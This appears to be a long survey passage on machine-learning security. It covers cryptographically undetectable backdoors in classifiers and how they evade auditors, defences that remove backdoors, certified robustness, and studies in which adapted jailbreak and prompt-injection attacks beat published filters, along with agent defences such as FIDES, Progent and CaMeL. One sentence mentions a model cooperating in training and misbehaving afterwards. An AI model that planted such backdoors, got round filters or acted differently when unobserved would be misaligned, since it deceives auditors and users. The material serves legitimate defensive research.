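A dishonest trainer can copy both tricks, by hiding a backdoor that only a secret key can open and by tampering only with the random numbers. The victim is worse off than in cryptography, because a bank that suspects its model would have to pay for training again, whereas a user who suspects a key can generate a new one with different software in a second. It is also less clear what an honestly trained model should look like, so any definition of "undetectable" has to specify the training algorithm the company was supposed to use.

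### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as two efficient algorithms. Backdoor trains a classifier h and outputs a secret key along with it. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x for which the classifier gives the opposite answer:

h(x′) = −h(x), where +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject".

Whether anyone can detect the backdoor is then a security game.

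1. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it trains a classifier with the honest algorithm, and on tails it uses Backdoor.
2. The auditor examines the classifier.
3. The auditor guesses how the coin fell.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor has a negligible advantage. The auditor may have black-box or white-box access, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee. This setup reverses the usual roles, since the bank's auditor is the adversary and a proof of security protects the dishonest company.

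The definition also implies that the backdoored model is accurate if the honest one is, since the auditor could otherwise tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Formally, an adversary who can have any inputs of its choice altered does at most negligibly better than one who has only the model. The definition compares the two adversaries because even an honestly trained model may have adversarial examples. Without this property, the company's first customer could set up a rival service.

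### A signature check inside the classifier

The black-box construction works for any classifier and needs only a digital signature scheme, which exists if one-way functions exist. The company trains a classifier honestly, then adds a part that checks signatures. This part splits each application into three pieces: the main content w, a bit y giving the desired decision, and a string σ in the low-order digits, where small changes go unnoticed.

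1. The model checks whether σ is a valid signature on (w, y), using a public key stored in its weights.
2. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the decision y.
3. Otherwise, it outputs whatever the honest classifier would.

To get an application approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs (w, y) with its private key, and writes the signature into the low-order digits.

The proof is a short reduction. A black-box auditor can distinguish the two models only by finding an input on which they differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the auditor would have to forge one without the private key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because signatures on old applications don't help anyone sign a new one.

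The input must have room for a signature, which is typically 512 bits long. A form with a name, an income and an amount has too few digits that could be changed without anyone noticing. A scanned payslip has millions of pixels, and the company could store the signature in the last bit of 512 of them.

An auditor who can read the weights may well find the signature check, since it is not disguised. The auditor can then remove the check or reject the model, but still can't trigger the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key.

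A bank that doesn't inspect the weights can't rely on further training to break the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to turn any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent never changes. The new network is redundant enough that slightly altering any single weight doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. However, a bank that tried to train such a model would notice that it didn't change, and ought to become suspicious.

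### A backdoor that survives inspection

The main white-box construction applies to networks that use random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer, and each unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, g·x multiplies them by the inputs and adds up the results, and b is a random shift. Training leaves g and b alone and sets only the weight of each unit in a final sum. The sign of the sum is the decision.

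The dishonest company changes only how it draws g. It picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −0.5. Adding s to an application shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of each cosine and so of the whole sum, which turns a rejection into an approval.

For example, take s = (1, 1) and a unit with g = (1.2, 0.3) and b = 0, so that g·s = 1.5. For the input (0.2, 0.4), g·x is 0.36 and the cosine is −0.64. For the altered input (1.2, 1.4), g·x is 1.86 and the cosine is +0.64.

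With only two inputs, an auditor could plot the values of g and see that they lie on parallel lines. With hundreds of inputs and a little added noise, the auditor would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to distinguish these values from ordinary random numbers. Any efficient method for doing so would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind that post-quantum encryption relies on.

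The company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so a proof of training wouldn't expose it unless the proof also covered the random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers, or generate them jointly with the company through a protocol that neither side can control.

This backdoor is easy to replicate. The company adds the same s to every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can find s by subtraction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later reported a more serious weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*: an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The tampering is still undetectable, but it gives the company no advantage over other attackers.

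The proof also depends heavily on the architecture. It uses the fact that the cosine repeats, and the auditor's task is hard because honest values of g come from a known random distribution. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which relies instead on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. Neither construction covers a deep network whose layers have all been trained. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known distribution, and they adapt the sparse principal component analysis construction to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers and gives experimental evidence that its backdoors survive several defences.

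*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both white-box undetectability and non-replicability. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. But the theorem applies only when honest training also ends by obfuscating the model. Such obfuscation is far too slow to use in practice, and a bank would have reason to be suspicious of any obfuscated model it received.

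### Planting collisions in an embedding

Some systems compress their input by multiplying it by a random matrix, which produces a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. This roughly preserves the distances between inputs. But if the matrix compresses enough, some pairs of different inputs must have almost identical embeddings. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) shows, under standard assumptions about lattices, that no efficient algorithm can find such pairs when the inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range.

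Bogdanov and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can plant pairs of inputs that it knows have nearly the same embedding. The trainer picks a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix at random on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the embedding. For example, suppose z is (1, 1, −1, 1) and a row is (0.9, −1.3, 0.4, 0.8). The row's product with the input (5, 2, 7, 3) is 7.1, and adding z to get (6, 3, 6, 4) leaves it at 7.1.

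In the loan example, the trainer could flip a decision with a small change to the input, whereas here it can make a large change that barely affects the model's output. This might let someone get a forbidden image past a filter that compares embeddings. A trainer can also use the secret honestly, by revealing z to prove that it trained the model.

For a network that compresses n inputs to m numbers, even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. This bound is stronger than the 2022 theorems because it doesn't limit the auditor's computing power, but weaker because the advantage it allows is far from negligible. If the network compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.1, and an efficient test achieves an advantage of that order. Reducing √(m/n) to 0.001 would take a compression of a million to one.

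In return, the gap within each planted pair shrinks by a factor of about 2 to the power n/m, or 2¹⁰⁰ in this example. No efficient attacker without z can find pairs nearly that close. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about 24 binary digits, so it would round away most of this improvement, but the trainer would still keep a large advantage.

The theorem covers deep networks, which the 2022 white-box proofs do not. It requires that the first layer stay random during training and that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences much. Typical language models fail the first condition because training changes their first layer.

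### Why ordinary planted backdoors are easier to find

Most experiments concern a weaker attacker, who adds mislabelled examples to the training data and leaves the rest of training alone. The attacker might add applications that contain an odd phrase and label them all "approve". Researchers have several ways to find such backdoors, including spectral methods, which identify a group of training examples that stand out together in the model's internal activations, and trigger inversion, which is a search for a pattern that changes the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues take the success of spectral methods as a sign that poisoning is unlikely to meet their definition of undetectable.

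These experiments don't establish what a stronger attacker could do. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors that evaded existing detectors by editing weights directly, but future detectors might still catch them. A detector's success on poisoned models also doesn't show that it would find a backdoor in the random numbers, and for the lattice construction, the proof shows that it wouldn't.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains part of the difference. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of m examples. If the attack works, the trained model responds to triggers and not to other inputs, so it is a program that recognises triggers. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training to get one too. So an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to install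 a rule that is infeasible to learn, such as a signature check.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules with secret keys. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as they got more data. When learning the key amounted to solving a hard lattice-type problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem helps a defender who already has a representative set of triggers, perhaps from investigating an earlier attack, but not a bank that has never knowingly seen an altered application. It also leaves open whether the bank could detect that a backdoor exists. The theorem doesn't apply to the company in the loan example, because the company can write a signature check directly into the weights.

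### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to defend against backdoors without first checking for them. It uses a technique from the 1980s called random self-reduction. The client asks the model several random questions and works out the answer to its own question from the replies, instead of trusting the model's direct answer.

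*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives a textbook version for polynomials. In the simplest case, the correct score is a linear formula modulo 101, say 3a + 2b, and the client knows only that the formula is linear. The client wants the score for (10, 20), which should be 70, but the trainer has corrupted the model's answer for exactly that input.

1. The client draws a random direction, (33, 58).
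2. It takes one step from (10, 20) to (43, 78), and the model answers 83.
3. It takes another step to (76, 35), after reducing modulo 101, and the model answers 96.
4. The three points lie on a line, so the scores go up by equal steps. The client subtracts 13 from 83 and gets 70.

Each of the two questions, taken separately, is uniformly random, so the trainer can't tell which inputs to corrupt. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, this procedure fails at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of five independent runs reduces the failure rate to less than one in 10,000. To do better, the trainer would have to make the model wrong much more often, and the client would notice that in an ordinary accuracy test. For a polynomial of degree d, the client needs d + 1 questions instead of two.

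Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to real numbers, where it is harder to choose points on a line that each look like a random input. Their definition of security requires the cleaned-up answer to be nearly the same whichever accurate model the trainer supplied. The method needs only black-box access. The basic linear version uses no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, so it can take much less work than training a new model.

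The guaranteed score is less precise than the supplied model's. With 100 features, the theorem requires the supplied model to be accurate to within 0.005 points on most inputs to guarantee a score accurate to within 10 points. The trainer can still choose the score within that 10-point margin, which could decide a borderline loan. An improved version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is benign.

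The larger obstacle is the assumption that the correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Another version removes backdoors from whole classifiers for certain yes-or-no tasks, including any that a shallow decision tree can solve. Real loan applicants are not evenly spread, and nobody knows whether creditworthiness is close to a simple formula. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure of this kind.

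Smoothing needs less structure than random self-reduction. The client runs the model on many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, and takes the average or most common answer. This removes a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change to the input that triggers it. But a trainer who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input. Random self-reduction avoids the second attack by querying the model on inputs far from the client's own.

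### Checking one input at a time

In the undetectability theorems, an auditor has a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is triggering a backdoor.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
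2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The challenger flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender says which pair it received.

A class is defendable if some defender strategy wins this game with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it along with both functions could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and no defender could tell which was which.

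With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with probability close to 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The defender can win by relearning the function and comparing its predictions with the suspect function's answers. Suppose the function class has a VC dimension of 10 and the backdoor changes one input in 10,000. The defender labels about 2,000 random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. At least 80% of such samples contain no altered input, so the prediction usually reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. With enough votes, the proof gives a success rate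 of about 98.5%. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, the proof gives the same rate only if the backdoor changes at most one input in a billion.

This strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, an efficient defence also exists. The reverse does not always hold, and defending can take much less computation than learning. For decision trees with evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs, the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before it reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs such a long path, so the defender rejects inputs that take one.

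Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence can detect backdoors in general programs of moderate size. The attacker writes a program that treats the trigger as a special case, then obfuscates the program to hide that case from the defender.

| Defence | Assumption about the task | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
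| Random self-reduction | Correct answers nearly follow a simple formula, and the input distribution is known | It can choose the model and the input, but not the task |
| Smoothing | Similar inputs have similar correct answers | Its changes are smaller than the noise, and it has not corrupted the whole neighbourhood |
| Relearning and voting | The class of functions is simple enough to learn | The trigger is random, and the backdoor changes very few other inputs |
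| Proof of training with trusted random numbers | The client can specify the training method | It has not poisoned the data |

The last defence prevents backdoors instead of removing them, but it requires the client to specify the training method. It suits a client who is buying only computing power, but not a bank that hires the company for its expertise and has no method of its own.

### Open questions

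In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several open problems about backdoors, including whether a trainer can plant an undetectable one without a special structure such as the cosine. The embedding result partly answers this because it needs no cosine, but it requires a frozen random layer and produces a different kind of backdoor.

AISI also asks whether further training removes backdoors. Gradient descent can leave the signature version unchanged, as with the redundant network. The question is open for the lattice version, because the proof assumes that the random features stay fixed once drawn.

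A third problem is to find a natural class of functions that has an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm. If defence were possible only for functions that are easy to learn, the clients it protected could often train a model themselves. Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas as a candidate. Looking for unusual signals inside a formula may not reveal a trigger, because they give an example of a backdoored formula in which every part receives only common combinations of signals, even on the trigger.

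Their interest in backdoors comes from a different worry, that a model might learn by itself to cooperate during training and misbehave afterwards. In that case nobody would choose the trigger at random, so their theorems don't apply directly. However, the developer would have the whole record of training. In their obfuscation example, a defender who had the key used to build the backdoored program could easily find the trigger, so they propose studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

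## When is a model secure against hostile inputs?

An attacker who had no part in training a model can still search for inputs that it gets wrong. For image classifiers, researchers usually define security with a game in which the attacker may change a real input only slightly. Attackers can write whatever they like in the email and web pages that a language model reads, so the most reliable defences limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

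### The robustness game

The search for an adversarial example, as Choi and Wu define it, becomes a game, with M for the model and f for the correct answers:

1. The challenger trains M and draws an input x at random from the population.
2. The adversary receives x, along with either the weights of M or the right to query it.
3. The adversary returns an input x′ at distance at most r from x.
4. The adversary wins if M(x′) ≠ f(x).

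An adversary that returns x unchanged wins whenever the model was already wrong, so the baseline for the adversary's win rate is the model's ordinary error rate. The game assumes that no change within r alters the correct answer. If r is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the adversary can win even though the model correctly answers "8".

For a picture, the distance is usually either the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values or the largest change to any one value. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes such distances as stand-ins for how easily someone would notice the change and the resources the attacker needs to make it.

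Distance is a poor stand-in for visual similarity under some simple changes. If a picture has black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. That is the largest possible distance, but a viewer sees the same stripes. Rotations cause a similar problem. The sender of a hostile email doesn't have to stay close to any original message, so a limit on distance doesn't describe that attack.

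### Why small changes can be enough

Choi and Wu give a probabilistic argument that adversarial examples are hard to avoid when inputs are long. Suppose an input is a string of n random bits and the model is wrong on a fraction μ of all strings. An inequality due to Michel Talagrand then guarantees that the share of strings within b bit flips of an error is at least

1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ.

If the model is wrong on 1% of strings, this share reaches 99% when b is about 3√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 304 flips, or 3% of the bits. For strings of a million bits, that is about 3,035 flips, or 0.3%.

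To see why √n appears, suppose a model is wrong exactly when a 10,000-bit string contains more than 5,116 ones, which is true of about 1% of strings. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50, so nearly all strings have between 4,880 and 5,120 ones. An attacker therefore needs at most about 240 flips to push almost any string over the threshold. Talagrand's inequality gives a similar result for any set of errors that makes up 1% of strings.

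Making the model more accurate helps only a little. If it is wrong on only one string in a million, the bound for 10,000-bit strings rises from 304 flips to about 430.

The argument assumes that the bits are independent, and Choi and Wu treat other distributions as a separate question. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the numbers above don't transfer directly to real pictures. The argument also covers only almost every input, and it doesn't provide a way to find the errors. The owner of a planted backdoor can find an error near any input, with far fewer changes. A nearby error doesn't always win the robustness game, since its correct answer may differ from the original input's.

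### Certified robustness

Some methods can prove that every input within distance r of a given input gets the same answer from the model. This proof, called a certificate, covers every attack within that distance.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each neuron could take under attack. Suppose a neuron computes 3a − b + 1, where a is 1 and b is 2, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.1. The neuron's value is normally 2, and the attacker can only move it between 1.6 and 2.4. If the model's answer depends only on whether this value is positive, the attacker cannot change the answer. For large networks, the calculation takes a lot of memory and usually needs approximations.

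Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that can also remove backdoors, works with almost any model. Suppose a service adds noise with standard deviation σ, and let p be a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote and q an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certified distance is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, r is 0.64. The service estimates p and q from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

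Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate does not yet amount to security, mainly because it shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model that gives the same answer to everything could certify every input. Or suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by more than r, until the model confidently answers "speed limit". The service can then certify that no small change to the altered picture would change that answer. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't reveal the tampering.

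They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted people, because certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees that the certified distance is 0.64 knows not to search within that distance.

Their third objection is that attackers may not keep their changes small by the chosen measure of distance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each by one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, nobody will notice, but the distance from the original picture is 1.5, more than twice the certified 0.64.

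Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and turn certificates into security theatre. They don't support this prediction with evidence of how people who deploy certified models behave.

It is better to treat certificates as a claim about the robustness game. If a model classifies 70% of test inputs correctly and with a certified distance of at least r, an adversary limited to r can win on only about 30% of inputs from the same population. This is a proper security guarantee, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether a particular input has been altered. But it is only useful if real attackers stay within r, and for most applications nobody can show that they do.

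### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most defences for language models have no security proof, so the evidence for them is that they survived testing. Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can read about the defence and design an attack to defeat it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we should assume that they will.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

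Defences of every type tested failed against adapted attacks. Two defences that reword or mark up the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injections. Adapted attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters that screen text for attacks, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

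An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

In a competition, more than 500 human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%.

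Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power, who could also see the filter's confidence score in the tests of filters. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models against a weaker attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, sees only whether an attack worked, and gets six rounds to improve it with the help of another language model.

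Even this attacker did much better than the fixed attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. Against ProtectAI's filter it rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had exceeded 90%. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so the gap can't be attributed to the attacker's strength alone. But it shows that an attack success rate means little unless the tester also describes the attacker.

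A low attack success rate may also not be due to the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence tested on that model against this attack would appear highly effective.

Designers can't show that a model is secure by attacking their own defences either. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen defences for image classifiers whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to those defences.

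### Keeping data from giving orders

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives commands and data through the same channel. Villa and colleagues explain that models can't distinguish instructions in the user's request from instructions in the material they process. Developers train models to prioritize the system's instructions, then the user's, then the output of tools. This training makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

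Other defences assume the model will sometimes be fooled and use ordinary code outside the model to block actions such as forwarding the bank statement in the email game.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, the other who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions on all of its sources. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a fixed policy. A policy might forbid payments once untrusted text has influenced the model, and forbid emails to anyone not allowed to read the contents.

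With these rules alone, an agent could no longer take most actions once it had opened an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables that the planning model can refer to but not read. If the user wants the latest emails summarised and sent to a colleague, the planner calls a separate model, which has no tools, to write the summary into another variable. The planner then sends that variable unread. If the next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request, the separate model can answer yes or no. A policy may allow the planner to read this answer, since an attacker can influence only one bit.

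Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data cannot flow directly to places where the policy forbids it. An observer might still learn a little from which tools the agent calls. A malicious email can also cause the separate model to write a false or empty summary.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls the agent's permissions instead of tracking data. A language model reads the user's request, such as "carry out the to-do list Alice emailed me", and writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what arguments.

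1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary on the chat service Slack, so the language model proposes permission to read recent emails and post messages. A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) detects that this expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name. Narrowing needs no approval.
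4. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow it to send email, so the system blocks the call.

The guarantee is that permissions never grow without approval. In the main experiments, however, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The resulting scores measure how well the language model writes rules and provide little evidence about the guarantee. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them may be practical.

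CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can then alter only the value of a variable, and the system checks where each value came from before it calls a tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who edits the file can't add a step to the program but can still change the account number, so the policy has to block payments to an account number read from an untrusted file.

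| System | What it guarantees | What injected text can still do | Attack success | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No direct flow of data that the policy forbids | Falsify a summary; leak a little through the choice of tools | AgentDojo: 0 attacks, against 152 on an unprotected agent | Completes about 50% of tasks with GPT-4o, against 84% unprotected |
| Progent | Permissions don't grow without approval | Misuse permitted tools; falsify text | AgentDojo: 1.0%, down from 39.9%. ASB, another benchmark: 3.9%, down from 70.3%. Ma and colleagues' attack: 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini | Up to 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests |
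| CaMeL | The planned steps don't change | Change a value, where the policy allows it | Below 10% for fixed attacks in Ma and colleagues' tests | The largest loss of any defence on four of their five models |

The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES comes from fixed attacks, and it excludes three successes that the benchmark had counted but Costa and colleagues dismissed after manual review. It still merits more confidence than a filter's zero, because the policy check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message. Ma and colleagues make the same point about CaMeL, with the condition that its policies are correct. Villa and colleagues worry that hostile text could cause Progent's rule-writing model to relax the rules. The solver would detect that the new rules allow more, but this helps only if the approver then rejects them.

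These guarantees reduce how many tasks agents complete and can slow them down. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was under the same policy checks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, two filters reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model, and CaMeL caused an even larger drop on four of the five. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

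Some of this loss of usefulness should be avoidable. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is reasonably useful only if it has a description of each output's format. These descriptions have to be written only once per tool. Better models also help. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

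The rest of the loss in usefulness comes from what users ask for. A user who says "do everything on the to-do list at this address" is asking the agent to follow instructions from a web page, and a rule that blocks an attacker's instructions there also blocks the user's request. In 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Such requests are also the most dangerous without a defence. On an unprotected GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 43.3% when the user specified everything.

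### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Whether a defence is possible at all can depend on what the model has to learn. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every classification task that someone can learn efficiently has at least one of the following:

- **A watermark.** The owner can train an accurate model and write secret test questions that look like ordinary inputs. Someone who steals the model and has little computing power gets too many of them wrong, while someone who trains a model from scratch gets them right.
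- **A defence.** A defender can train an accurate model that either answers an attacker's inputs well or detects that they are hostile. It must not raise the alarm on ordinary inputs.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can write inputs that look ordinary but cause too many errors in every model that a defender with similar resources could train.

Informally, the three options differ in who can handle trick questions that look like ordinary inputs. If a defender with the model can always spot or answer these questions, there is a defence. If not, the questions may still be easy for someone who uses more computing power to train a model from scratch, and then they work as a watermark. If they fool that person too, they are a transferable attack. The proof treats the owner and the thief as players in a game and examines their best strategies. Some tasks have more than one of the three,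 such as both a watermark and a defence.

The theorem requires the defender to have roughly the square of the attacker's computing power, which Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb. An attacker who uses 10¹⁵ operations, about a second's work for one AI processor, could force the defender to use 10³⁰, which would take a million such processors about 30 years.

If a task is simple enough to have limited VC dimension, an efficient defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Transferable attacks require a task with some cryptographic hardness. Głuch and colleagues prove that any such attack yields two very different sources of data that no defender of the given size can tell apart.

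They also construct a task with a transferable attack. The model has to determine which side of a hidden line each point lies on, and half of the points are homomorphically encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, then encrypts points very close to it. The defender can compute on these points but can't tell that they are unusually hard, because all the ciphertexts look alike. The defender's answers are encrypted too, and one answer has many valid encryptions, so strictly speaking this example falls outside the classification tasks that the theorem covers.

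Under cryptographic assumptions, some harmful requests get past any filter that is much weaker than the language model it protects.

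## Where does the transfer from cryptography break down?

Cryptographers can prove claims about a cipher's security because the attacker's winning condition is exact, the cipher's failure rate is practically zero, and its designer can make attacks harder by lengthening a key. Language models have no equivalent of these for most of the failures people worry about. Developers can partly make up for this by making narrower claims, and cryptography has some of the same problems.

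### The winning condition

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 191 tasks, most of them to break schemes submitted to NIST competitions. The model writes an attack script, and a program runs it against a fresh copy of the scheme with new secrets, so nobody has to judge the result. In a key-recovery task, the script must output the key. If the task is to guess a coin flip, the script must win at least 17 of 20 games, which blind guessing does about once in a thousand tries.

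No program can decide in this way whether an answer is harmful. The same description of how a poison works may help a nurse or a murderer. People also change their minds about what a model should answer. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk, argues that many reported jailbreak rates are artefacts of such changes. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so some benchmarks no longer match current safety policies. Vaikuntanathan lists several ways to get harmful prompts past filters, then remarks that the field still has no definition of alignment.

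If developers had a fast, exact test for harmful answers, they could use it to filter out every harmful answer, and no attacker could win. The encryption game avoids this problem because the challenger flips the coin and so knows which guess is correct, whereas nobody knows at the start whether a model's answer is harmful.

An experiment can use a slow test, such as a panel of human judges, but a slow test causes trouble in a proof. In Kalai's reduction, algorithm B has to check whether the attacker guessed the coin correctly. If only a panel can tell who won, B is no longer efficient.

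Judges also make mistakes, which limits what an experiment can measure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the judges wrongly call 2% of the harmless answers harmful. The measured rate of harmful answers will be about 2.1%, and about 95% of the answers judged harmful will be harmless.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that security as a whole has no single specification. Instead, security engineers write threat models for limited settings and state what each one leaves out. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have put less effort into stating these exclusions. For example, "the agent never pays an account that the user didn't name" is an exact winning condition that ordinary code can check, but a developer who claims only this should also state that the claim doesn't cover bad medical advice.

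### Failure without an attacker

A cipher's designer may aim to keep an attacker's advantage below 2⁻⁸⁰. A model that gave an unacceptable answer to only one ordinary prompt in a million would be very good, but at a billion prompts a day it would still give 1,000 unacceptable answers daily. Users still receive those answers even though Villa and colleagues subtract this baseline failure rate when they calculate advantage.

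Cryptographers take even rare errors seriously, because attackers can learn from them. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes an encryption scheme in which the receiver's decision to accept or reject a message reveals whether the noise in it is above a threshold. An attacker who can keep sending messages therefore learns about the noise that is supposed to hide messages.

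Repeating a computation can reduce errors if the errors are independent. If a model gets a prompt wrong 5% of the time at random, the majority of three runs is wrong 0.7% of the time. But an attacker looks for prompts that the model usually gets wrong. If it fails on a prompt 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97% of the time, so voting helps the attacker.

### The missing security parameter

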